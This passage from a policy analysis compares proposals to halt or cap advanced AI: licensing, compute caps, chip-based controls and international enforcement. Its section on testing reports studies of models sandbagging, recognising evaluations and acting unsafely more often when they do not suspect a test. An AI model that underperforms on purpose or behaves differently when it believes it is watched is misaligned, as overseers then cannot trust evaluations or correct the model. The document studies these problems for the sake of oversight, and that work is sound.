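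The bill would also apply before an ASI is built, by monitoring and restricting "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building one. Chips and large data centres are obvious candidates. If regulators treat them as precursors, much everyday enforcement would consist of measuring hardware, even though the offence concerns what an AI can do.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the government to back the bill, but that the government did not consider a ban the right approach. Private members' bills seldom become law without government backing. Miotti writes that ControlAI has also shared a draft American bill with congressional offices from both parties. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness.

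### Licences for training and computing

Under the plan, developers need a licence to train models above a certain size. ControlAI describes three kinds of licence in two later policy briefs, one for any country and one for Britain.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirements or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
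| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | Tracking hardware and checking the identity of customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Permission for the new use |

A Narrow Path sets its threshold for a training licence at ten times the absolute cap in Miotti's 2023 treaty. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds that cap but would not need a training licence under A Narrow Path. A company with a licence could also lawfully train a model larger than GPT-4. The American bill from Sanders and Casar uses the same training threshold for its pause.

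The compute licence starts at a fairly small facility, equal to about 100 H100s running in a 16-bit format or about 50 in an 8-bit format. A facility exactly at the limit, using half of its top speed, would need

$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{0.5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 6.3\ \text{years}$$

to reach the training threshold. A developer in a hurry would therefore have to use a licensed data centre, whose operator must know who the customer is. The operator could then ask for the training licence before the run begins.

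A developer could get around the limit by linking ten facilities, each just below it, and in principle finish in about eight months, although coordinating a run across separate sites would slow it down. Another could train several models below $10^{25}$ FLOP and merge them into a better one. Regulators can add up the capacity of facilities under common control and the computation used to train merged models, but only if companies disclose the connections or inspectors find them.

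The training licence has a different weakness. ControlAI wants applicants' plans to match the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI Summit, where they promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. A licence would improve on those promises by making them enforceable. But if the agency only checked whether each company followed its own plan, it could end up holding one developer to a lenient standard and another to a strict one.

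A Narrow Path makes companies responsible for using an emergency shutdown switch. One reader worried that they might hesitate because stopping a run would lose them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to regulators and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns, then noticed that the plan's proposed hardware controls seemed intended to do something similar. Until such hardware is common, governments would still depend on companies to act against their own interests.

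### Bans on behaviour and bans on computation

A ban on behaviour works better than a compute threshold when a small model is dangerous. If a developer distils a powerful hacking system into a model that took only $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, ControlAI's two compute thresholds may not apply, but its ban on systems that can escape still does. Nor can the developer avoid the ban by relying on heavy inference, because the ban depends on what the system can do.

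The disadvantage of banning capabilities is that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then somebody could steal it. MIRI's drafters settled for a compute cap for this reason. Checking capabilities is also more intrusive than checking compute. Inspectors can count chips without examining any model, but testing whether a model can escape requires access to the model itself, a rival's most valuable secret. Governments would resist giving foreign inspectors that access, particularly to military models.

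The rule on AIs that improve AIs avoids the timing problem because it concerns how a company works, and managers can know in advance whether they intend to let a model run experiments. Outsiders would still find compliance very hard to check, since a model helping with research looks much like a model doing any other office work.

Compute thresholds and behavioural bans work better together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) suggests that courts and regulators could use computation as an indicator of a system's risk when deciding whether a legal condition applies. Under ControlAI's plan, a large unlicensed training run could count as evidence that its developer was building a prohibited system, and the developer would have to show otherwise. This would make the behavioural bans easier to enforce against large projects, but not small ones.

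The method may eventually fail even for big projects. According to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, shrink the resources needed for superintelligence until nobody could monitor them. A reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulators cannot easily stop algorithmic progress by watching large data centres. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would slow one source of that progress, but human researchers could continue to improve algorithms themselves.

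### Enforcement at home and between states

National regulators would enforce Phase 0. They could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, fire teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. A company could not treat these penalties as a routine business cost, as it might a fine.

*A Narrow Path* calls for regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". This is hard to achieve anywhere when a government regards AI as vital to national power, and especially hard in China, where regulators answer to bodies led by the Communist Party. Local officials may also protect companies that bring growth to their region. When China's central government tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and the problem eased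 only after central inspectors arrived. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model for an AI agreement, because the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections there even though the regulators are not independent of the Party.

None of the domestic penalties would work against a government's own secret project, because a regulator would have to shut down something its own government had ordered. Against such projects, the plan relies on the international institutions of Phase 1, which also include a joint research project called GUARD. One reader compared it to an international Manhattan Project combined with a ban on competitors. GUARD could give states a reason to join, since members would share in work they had agreed not to do alone.

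The same reader suggested that companies might accept the plan more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. The money would help, but investors would expect products, and pressure to release them would make GUARD a poor judge of their safety. If GUARD is also to produce the evidence for ending the halt, its funding should not depend on what it finds.

A state's reasons for complying may also change over time. A country that relies on imported AI chips has much to lose from trade restrictions, but less once it can make its own. A Narrow Path addresses defection by states in Phase 1, after countries have adopted the national bans. Governments would be wiser to agree on the rewards for staying and the penalties for leaving before they start, while more of them still depend on one another for chips.

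Miotti now proposes that the United States begin with bilateral agreements to prevent superintelligence. Two governments can reach an agreement faster than a large group can negotiate a treaty. But if they disagree about whether one of them has broken it, there are no other members to decide by majority. Unless they had named an arbitrator or a joint inspectorate in advance, each would act on its own intelligence reports.

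### Twenty years, and what comes after

The twenty-year figure in *A Narrow Path* is ControlAI's estimate of how long the Phase 0 measures should hold, not an expiry date. If a parliament wrote it into law as an end date, the ban would lapse whether or not anyone had learned to control ASI.

ControlAI's summary of the phases ties progress to achievements. Phase 2 requires a stable international system and involves building a "robust science and metrology of intelligence", along with methods for engineering AI that is safe by design. Metrology, the science of measurement, matters to Miotti because developers currently cannot predict precisely what a new model will be able to do. He discusses this problem at length in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

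Both achievements leave room for dispute. In 2040, for example, American researchers might have a theory that correctly predicted the abilities of fifty new models before anyone trained them. The US government might then declare the science mature and propose building a larger model. The Chinese government might reply that all fifty models were small and that the theory may fail for bigger ones. The two governments could accept every measurement and still disagree about how far the results extend.

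They could narrow the disagreement by agreeing early on how accurate the predictions must be, for which sizes of model, and who would check them. GUARD might then test the theory on gradually larger models, in small steps. This would be much better than arguing over the meaning of "robust" twenty years later. They would still have to make a final judgement, because past successes can't guarantee that the next prediction will be correct, and a government that feared ASI more than it wanted it could always ask for another step.

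The stability requirement could cause more trouble, because it makes resumption depend partly on whether a state has breached the treaty. A state that wanted to prolong the halt could accuse a rival of cheating and argue that the system was not stable enough for Phase 2. The accusation would be hard to disprove, especially if it concerned the secret use of AI in research.

Even if the conditions were met, ASI might remain banned. ControlAI's stated goal for Phase 2 is transformative AI under human control, which could change the economy without outperforming humans at nearly every task. A government that expected the halt to end in superintelligence could later find that others had agreed only to transformative AI.

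The halt could also end much earlier through ordinary politics. Phase 0 rests on national laws, which a new parliamentary majority could repeal without breaking any international commitment, unless a Phase 1 treaty already bound the country. Miotti objects to the AI companies' calls for "pacing" because, he argues, slower progress towards superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. The same objection would apply to a twenty-year halt that governments abandoned before the Phase 2 research succeeded.

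## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024 to 2025)

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty asks states to agree now to a halt that would begin only if public experts later found that AI had become too dangerous, whereas ControlAI's plans would restrict AI as soon as governments adopted them. Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024, then developed it with Scholefield and Martin in a paper published in March 2025.

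In the article, signatories promise to halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI comes "too close to loss of control", the point at which humans could no longer stop a system from pursuing its goals. Barten considered all AI of the time far below that level, so the treaty would not have stopped any existing project. He proposed that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decide when AI has come too close.

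### What the earlier proposals agreed on

Scholefield and colleagues begin their 2025 paper by reviewing proposals for international agreements published since 2023. They found that most proposals use training computation to decide which models need regulation, with a threshold that would be revised as algorithms improve. Many also require model testing and good information security.

The proposals differ on where to set the threshold and what should happen above it. The highest figure, from the campaign group PauseAI, is 10,000 times the lowest. Robert Trager and colleagues chose a number in between, while Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues preferred to classify models by risk.

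| Proposal | Where regulation starts | What happens above that |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | $10^{21}$ FLOP | A ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Bilge | $10^{23}$ FLOP | Only an international laboratory may continue, up to $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Licensed firms may continue |
| PauseAI | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Developers may continue if evaluations allow it |
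| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | More than "tolerable" risk | Only an international laboratory may continue, until the risk is "unacceptable" |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A number the institutes choose | Developers may continue unless the institutes find unacceptable risk |

The review also found that researchers disagree about legal form. Some want a treaty with binding rules, and others think governments will manage only voluntary standards in the near future. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention, in which states accept general duties first and negotiate the details in later protocols. They advise listing those protocols at the start, with a timetable. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also postpones its hardest question, but it sets no deadline for the institutes to answer it.

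### From the threshold to the audits

The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also add other measures, such as a model's expected capabilities. A government would therefore have to sign before it knew which of its companies the treaty covered. Unlike Bilge's blueprint, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

A developer above the threshold would face three audits. One covers the model and consists of evaluations, which measure what it can do and how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The institutes or other public bodies would carry out at least some of these tests with access to the model's inner workings. This access could extend as far as reading its parameters, watching its internal calculations and fine-tuning it.

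The tests take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Barten warned in TIME that after another breakthrough, developers might reach AGI with a few months of training. An institute that tested a model twice a year could miss the entire training period.

Accredited private firms could do the other two audits. One covers information security, because a thief who copied a model could strip out its safeguards. The other covers governance, including risk management and safety culture, which international inspectors in the nuclear industry assess by reading documents and interviewing staff. The treaty sets no consequence for failing either audit. An institute could reasonably count poor security as part of a model's risk, but the treaty does not require it to.

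Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers use, and states would track chip sales and inspect data centres. These measures partly answer a question from a reader of the LessWrong copy of Barten's article, who had asked how states would verify each other's compliance. The treaty would "ideally" cover military models too. Otherwise, a government could continue a paused project by moving it to the defence ministry.

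### The finding that starts a pause

According to Scholefield and colleagues, the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. The next sentence requires states to ensure a pause if the institutes determine that it does pose such a risk. Testers could easily finish an audit having found nothing alarming but without being convinced. The developer could then continue, because the duty to pause applies only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. A rule that no run may continue past an audit date without approval would close the gap.

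The provisions don't define "unacceptable" or list the evidence required for a finding. The institutes may ask for a safety case showing that risks stay below "quantified levels", but the provisions don't specify those levels. When Barten posted the article as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024), a reader called harfe objected that it left the crucial details to the institutes. Barten replied that he was outlining a solution and that others would have to settle "the crucial question of when to pause". Four months later, the paper still left that question to the institutes.

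Both texts borrow an example from nuclear safety. The article suggests that developers of more general AI might have to show that the risk of loss of control is below 0.002 percent a year, or one accident every 50,000 years on average, which Barten describes as the threshold accepted for reactors. A footnote in the paper cites an American regulatory goal of keeping the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 0.01 percent a year, or one accident every 10,000 years. Neither threshold carries over easily to AI, because a reactor can suffer core damage without killing anyone, while Barten fears that loss of control could lead to human extinction.

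The article's figure also applies to each model separately. An earlier projection put 165 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. If each ran exactly at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.00002)^{165} \approx 0.33\%\ \text{a year},$$

or about one chance in 300. States would need a limit on the total as well.

Nobody could confirm such a small risk by watching models run, because it would take about 150,000 model-years without a loss of control to be 95 percent confident that the annual risk was below 0.002 percent. Nuclear engineers instead calculate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable way to break a model into parts whose failure rates they know, so the number would in practice be based on expert judgement.

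The article would halt all potentially unsafe training in every signatory, whereas the paper would require states to pause development only of the model that failed. If the institutes found OpenAI's newest model unacceptable, Google could continue developing a similar one until its own model was audited. OpenAI could also keep using the paused model internally, even to help with AI research, because the provision covers only development.

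### Which institute decides

Under the paper's proposal, the institutes decide jointly, but it sets no voting rule. The paper cites Marta Ziosi and colleagues, who expect that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. In that case, the American institute would examine OpenAI's models, a Chinese one would examine DeepSeek's, and each would have to recognise the other's results.

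The American institute might clear a model that the Chinese institute, after reading the American report, considers an unacceptable risk. Requiring unanimity for a pause would let the American institute protect an American company, while letting either institute trigger one would allow the Chinese institute to stop its country's main competitor. Without a rule for such disagreements, the American government would probably follow its own institute, and China could not show that the United States had broken the treaty.

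The treaty can work only if the United States and China both join, but China's place in the network is unclear. Barten's article includes China among the countries with an institute. Scholefield and colleagues report that China has no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work. A South China Morning Post article in favour of the treaty, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, says the existing network excludes China and must let it join.

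### Restarting a paused model

The treaty has no clause on restarting. The natural reading is that a pause lasts as long as the finding behind it, so the institutes would have to test the model again and withdraw the finding. A clean report from a private security auditor would not be enough. The treaty also has no voting rule, and if withdrawal needed unanimity, one institute could prolong a pause indefinitely.

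Developers usually fix a model's dangerous behaviour by training it further, which a pause on development forbids. A workable agreement would have to allow this training under supervision. The general halt in Barten's article raises a harder problem, because a company that wanted to start a new model would have nothing to submit for testing.

Developers might still have to meet the 0.002 percent figure. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns against very high absolute standards for lifting a halt. He points out that waiting has its own dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which safe superintelligence might reduce. His illustrative figure for existential risks other than AI is 0.1 percent a year. In his simplified model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI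 by more than the risk from waiting.

If a year of research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1.95 percent, development should go ahead under Carlsmith's model but not under Barten's standard. Few governments could tell their citizens that they had accepted a one-in-fifty chance of extinction, and Carlsmith treats the model as an idealisation. But he is right that a halt needs a realistic procedure for approving the next step, and he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a halt without one.

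### The case for agreeing early and stopping later

Barten's main argument is that a conditional treaty can win broader political support than an immediate global pause. Many people reject a pause because human-level AI may be far off and current systems are useful. A conditional treaty lets them keep today's AI, along with future systems built for a single task such as climate modelling, and people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can all sign it. The proposal builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended in 2024, under which developers agree in advance what they will do if a model shows a specified dangerous ability.

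Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to stop if stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary. He also explains why rivals might use them. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country races to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither races. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, but if it expects the rival to hold back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent.

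Signing a treaty in advance could give both governments reason to expect restraint from each other. The audit finding would then be their signal to begin. This works only if both governments believe the finding, and Carlsmith notes that a leader who dismisses the danger would race anyway.

### Stopping too late

A LessWrong reader summarised the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, makes the same objection in arguing for a stricter treaty. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, and so should brake now.

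Barten could answer that an agreement to halt later is better than none, and that the institutes could set their limit well below the point of danger. The first point is strong if governments would refuse an immediate halt. The second depends on how well the institutes can measure how close a model is to that point. Waiting also makes the halt harder to enforce, because the treaty doesn't limit chip production or research in the meantime. By the time the institutes found that the limit had been reached, companies would have more chips and better algorithms, and might already have finished the dangerous model.

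### Whether tests can support the decision

Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluation is an immature science. They quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade any policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

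Righetti's reassurance about models that fail the task holds only if they perform as well as they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. It concludes that current methods don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave.

Models also sometimes recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such awareness in about 9 percent of transcripts in one evaluation. That figure excludes suspicions the model didn't write down. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that models could barely tell its ordinary coding tasks from real use. But when asked, two Claude models could identify its tests for sabotage of AI safety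 research. This is a problem for the treaty because a decision to halt would depend much more on tests of dangerous behaviour than on ordinary tasks.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when it seemed to suspect a test and 39 percent when it didn't. An auditor who saw only the episodes where the model seemed suspicious would underestimate the danger. But the gap may arise because the model suspects a test when a hazard is obvious, and obvious hazards are easier to avoid. In one episode, a model guessed that the right answer might be to refuse, but followed the unsafe instruction.

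Experiments that alter a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, which used openly available models, altering the reasoning had little or no effect on the models' answers.

The choice of test format can matter as much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. The same model could therefore score 95 percent in one format and 80 percent in another. If the pass mark were 90 percent, a government could choose the format in which its companies' models passed. The institutes could agree on formats beforehand, but developers might then train their models for those tests.

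The treaty lets development continue by default, so it relies heavily on tests that find no danger, which are weaker evidence than tests that find some. Its three audits and access to the model's inner workings should catch some failures that a simple test would miss. Testers can, for example, fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities, but nobody has shown that these measures would catch enough failures.

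### Institutes that answer to governments

Barten calls the institutes independent of AI companies because they are public. They are much less independent of governments, which fund them and can change their purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An institute that recommended stopping its country's leading company would be asking its government to give up an advantage.

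A government might treat a dangerous result as a reason to keep the model for itself. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. The Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from it, and Anthropic disabled both models. The administration acted to control who could use the models, but did not order Anthropic to stop developing them.

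A reader of *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, Barten's summary of the paper, doubted that the leading states would accept burdens they considered disproportionate, and compared those states to large polluters in climate talks. Barten had argued in TIME that once the most powerful countries signed, each would want to verify that the others complied. That gives each country a reason to expose a rival's dangerous model, but not to report its own. The paper suggests that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states. Having that body audit models as well would help more, if governments let its testers in.

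## Compute caps and accounting rules in Keep the Future Human (2025)

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves a network of institutes to choose a compute threshold and how to calculate it. *Keep the Future Human* proposes both. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, but he wrote it in his own name. He would prohibit AI that took more than $10^{27}$ FLOP to train or that runs faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. He also explains how to count operations when one model helps produce another, which the three earlier texts barely address.

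Aguirre's plan starts with national law and leads to an international agreement. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but expects its outright bans and single international developer to need even more political will.

### The two caps

Milder rules apply well below the caps.

| Rule | Training | Running speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report their computation | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s |
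| Developers can avoid strict liability by showing that they used little computation | Below $10^{26}$ FLOP or less | Below $10^{19}$ FLOP/s or less |
| Nobody may train or run the system | Above $10^{27}$ FLOP | Above $10^{20}$ FLOP/s |

When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, no model had reached the training cap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computation, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, half the cap. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would grow from Grok 4's size to the cap in about five months. Aguirre's cap would therefore stop the next scale of model, whereas the $10^{24}$ caps of Miotti and MIRI prohibit a scale that developers have already passed.

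Some developers may have crossed $10^{27}$ too. On the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at probably $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and *My picture of the present in AI* describes Mythos as plausibly among the first models big enough to make use of $10^{27}$. These are outsiders' guesses. If they are right, Anthropic could keep running the model during the plan's first step, which pauses only new training runs, but would have to switch it off once the permanent cap took effect, because that cap also covers running models.

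In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an earlier version of the essay, Aguirre (2023) suggested that the threshold between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them might lie near $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 cap is a hundred times higher. Aguirre presents it as a starting figure that might be raised or lowered as knowledge improves, but a sceptical government could reasonably ask why the limit rose along with the industry's training runs.

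### Why speed has its own limit

A cap on training alone would not stop developers from getting better results by using more computation at inference, as Ord warned. They could also connect many copies of a model that check and build on one another's work. Aguirre also worries about groups of AI systems that improve themselves within hours or weeks. He lists inference speed as the main constraint on that process, so limiting it would give people more time to notice and intervene.

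*Keep the Future Human* sets its cap at the computing speed it estimates OpenAI's o3 would need to solve a set of reasoning puzzles as fast as a person. The model probably used $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ operations per puzzle, and competent people take perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so matching them would require about $10^{20}$ FLOP/s.

Writing ordinary text takes far less. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 performed 560 trillion operations per token and needed about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s to match human thought, at seven tokens a second. This looks like a slip by a factor of a thousand. A model usually performs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses, so 560 trillion operations would imply 280 trillion parameters, vastly more than anyone attributes to GPT-4. With 560 billion operations per token, the required speed is about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s, and the cap would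 allow

$$\frac{10^{20}}{4 \times 10^{12}} = 25\ \text{million}$$

copies to work at once. The practical number would be lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text. Even so, a connected group of a million models would be a formidable workforce, and Aguirre accepts that his caps might allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

How the speed cap applies also depends on what counts as one system. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its computation that year roughly evenly between research and inference. Half of that capacity has a top speed of nearly $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. OpenAI would be far over the cap if a regulator treated all of ChatGPT as one system, but far below it if each conversation counted as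 a separate system.

Aguirre describes the limit as applying to a system of "connected" neural networks and other software, which favours the second reading for unrelated customers. Copies that exchange messages would count together. But inspectors could not tell which copies were in contact from a record of how fast the chips are running, so they would also need some information about the traffic between copies.

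Newer chips create another difficulty because inference performance can improve much more than raw FLOP/s suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate that one NVIDIA GB300 can handle eight times as much agent work as the older H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. Memory and the links between chips account for part of the difference. A cap on a cluster's top speed would therefore let its owner get more work from newer chips. Counting the operations chips actually perform would be a better rule and is closer to Aguirre's formal definition.

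### Which operations count

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* base the accounting on a "compute causal graph". For a given AI output, the graph includes every digital computation whose result could have changed that output, including preparing the data, training the model and running it. If another AI wrote some of the data, the graph also includes the computation behind that AI, and continues backwards to a point where a person made a significant change.

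A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the total of the model it came from, plus the computation used in fine-tuning. The total for a model trained on a larger model's answers also includes the larger model's training. Aguirre gives no example of merging two models, but the definition implies that the developer must add their totals. If both came from the same original model, that model's training should count only once, because the graph contains each computation once.

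Suppose a company uses $7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a large model and $0.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to have it write practice problems with solutions. The company then uses $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a smaller model on these problems and solutions, and $0.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to fine-tune the smaller model.

| Counting rule | Total for the smaller model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its main training run only | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Permitted |
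| Its training, fine-tuning and the generation of its data | $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ | Permitted |
| Aguirre's rule | $1.06 \times 10^{27}$ | Prohibited |
| Aguirre's rule, if staff significantly changed the generated data | $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ | Permitted |

Aguirre's rule closes the loophole of training a strong model in small, separate steps. But it depends on the word "significant", which he doesn't define. Correcting one solution in a hundred probably shouldn't count as significant, but rewriting them all probably should. A company near the cap would have a strong incentive to pay people to edit the data and then claim the changes were significant, even if the smaller model still gained most of the larger one's abilities.

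A similar problem affects trial runs. Aguirre excludes trial models discarded "on the basis of human judgment". If a company trained five trial versions with $10^{26}$ FLOP each and an employee chose the best, the other four would not count. If a program made the choice, the definition suggests that all five should count, since each result could have changed the outcome. There could also be a case in between, where an employee only approves the program's recommendation.

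If the rule were applied literally, the graph would also grow too large for a company to trace. Web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text, and engineers use AI assistants to write training software. Training each of these systems could have affected the new model, so the compute used would count toward the total unless a person significantly changed the system's output. A usable standard would need to let developers ignore sources whose contribution falls below a set minimum.

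Aguirre also describes the cap in two ways. The main essay limits the computation behind any output, while the appendices limit the computation used to train a model. If two models, each trained with $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, write an answer together, the output has $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP behind it and breaks the first limit, even though neither model breaks the second.

The output limit would also restrict how long an AI could work alone. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and running at the speed cap would use the remaining $10^{26}$ in a million seconds, or about twelve days. After that, somebody would have to significantly change its work before it could lawfully continue. This may be a useful safeguard, but Aguirre doesn't mention it, and the appendices' version of the cap would not have this effect.

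### Reports and controls built into chips

Aguirre wants an official standards body, such as NIST in the United States, to turn these principles into a technical standard. He considers existing guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, less precise and says they count less computation. At first, developers would send regulators good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, each output would carry a cryptographically signed record of its computation.

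The companies that hold the chips would report separately. Their records could show that a developer had claimed less computation than its chips performed, but not that a model had learned from another company's system. Outsiders could do little to supply the missing information. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training computation from a model's benchmark scores, a method too indirect to prove a violation.

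Aguirre prefers to count 16-bit operations, but his chip equivalents for the reporting threshold of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s do not all use that count. He equates the threshold with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The H100 figure fits a 16-bit count, but the B200 figure requires $10^{16}$ FLOP/s per chip, which a B200 reaches only in a 4-bit format. In 16-bit operations the threshold is about 440 B200s, so an owner of 200 could not tell whether they had to report.

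The chips would also enforce the rules. Each could contain a secret key for signing messages, and Aguirre describes several controls that use it:

- A trusted station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away.
- The chip connects only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
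- The chip performs a licensed amount of work and then stops until a "governor" sends permission to continue.
- The chip helps to produce proof of the code, data and computation behind a training run.

By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. Aguirre notes that the system could instead require signatures from several governors. If Chinese data centres needed permission from both Washington and Beijing, Washington could shut them down during an unrelated dispute. If either signature were enough, each government could approve its own violations. Requiring permission from any four of seven states, for example, would reduce both risks, but Aguirre does not propose a number.

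He argues that these controls are less intrusive than they sound, because only large clusters would need them and inspectors could see how much computation took place without seeing the data or the model. The supply chain also makes the controls easier to enforce, since one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would also be hard to hide, because it would take at least 200,000 chips, according to an estimate by an Epoch researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

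Aguirre says that current chips have the hardware for a first version of the controls, but that robust controls would require new designs. Older chips would remain in use without them. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that continued, chips less than a year old would make up about 60 percent of total capacity, so redesigned chips could quickly become the majority, but the older chips would still have enough capacity for several prohibited runs.

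### From an American pause to an international agency

In Aguirre's example, the American executive branch first asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed $10^{27}$ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips "manufactured in the US". Read literally, the last condition would miss most foreign users of NVIDIA chips, because TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Aguirre probably meant chips that American companies design.

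Binding rules on registering large runs and controlling chips would follow within about a year. The United States, China and other countries able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict chip exports to countries outside the agreement. Eventually the chips would report directly to the agency as well as to their owners.

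Starting in the United States makes sense because so much of the hardware is there. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. But the US government would tell other governments that it might lift the initial pause if they did not take similar steps. If diplomacy failed, American companies could then resume without any evidence that larger models were safe. Aguirre sets no deadline for other governments and leaves the United States to judge whether they have done enough.

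### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Computation alone cannot identify every dangerous model, so Aguirre also classifies systems by three properties. Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Strong generality means that it can do a wide range of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

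| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| No strong property | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set limits, plus specific safeguards |
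| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

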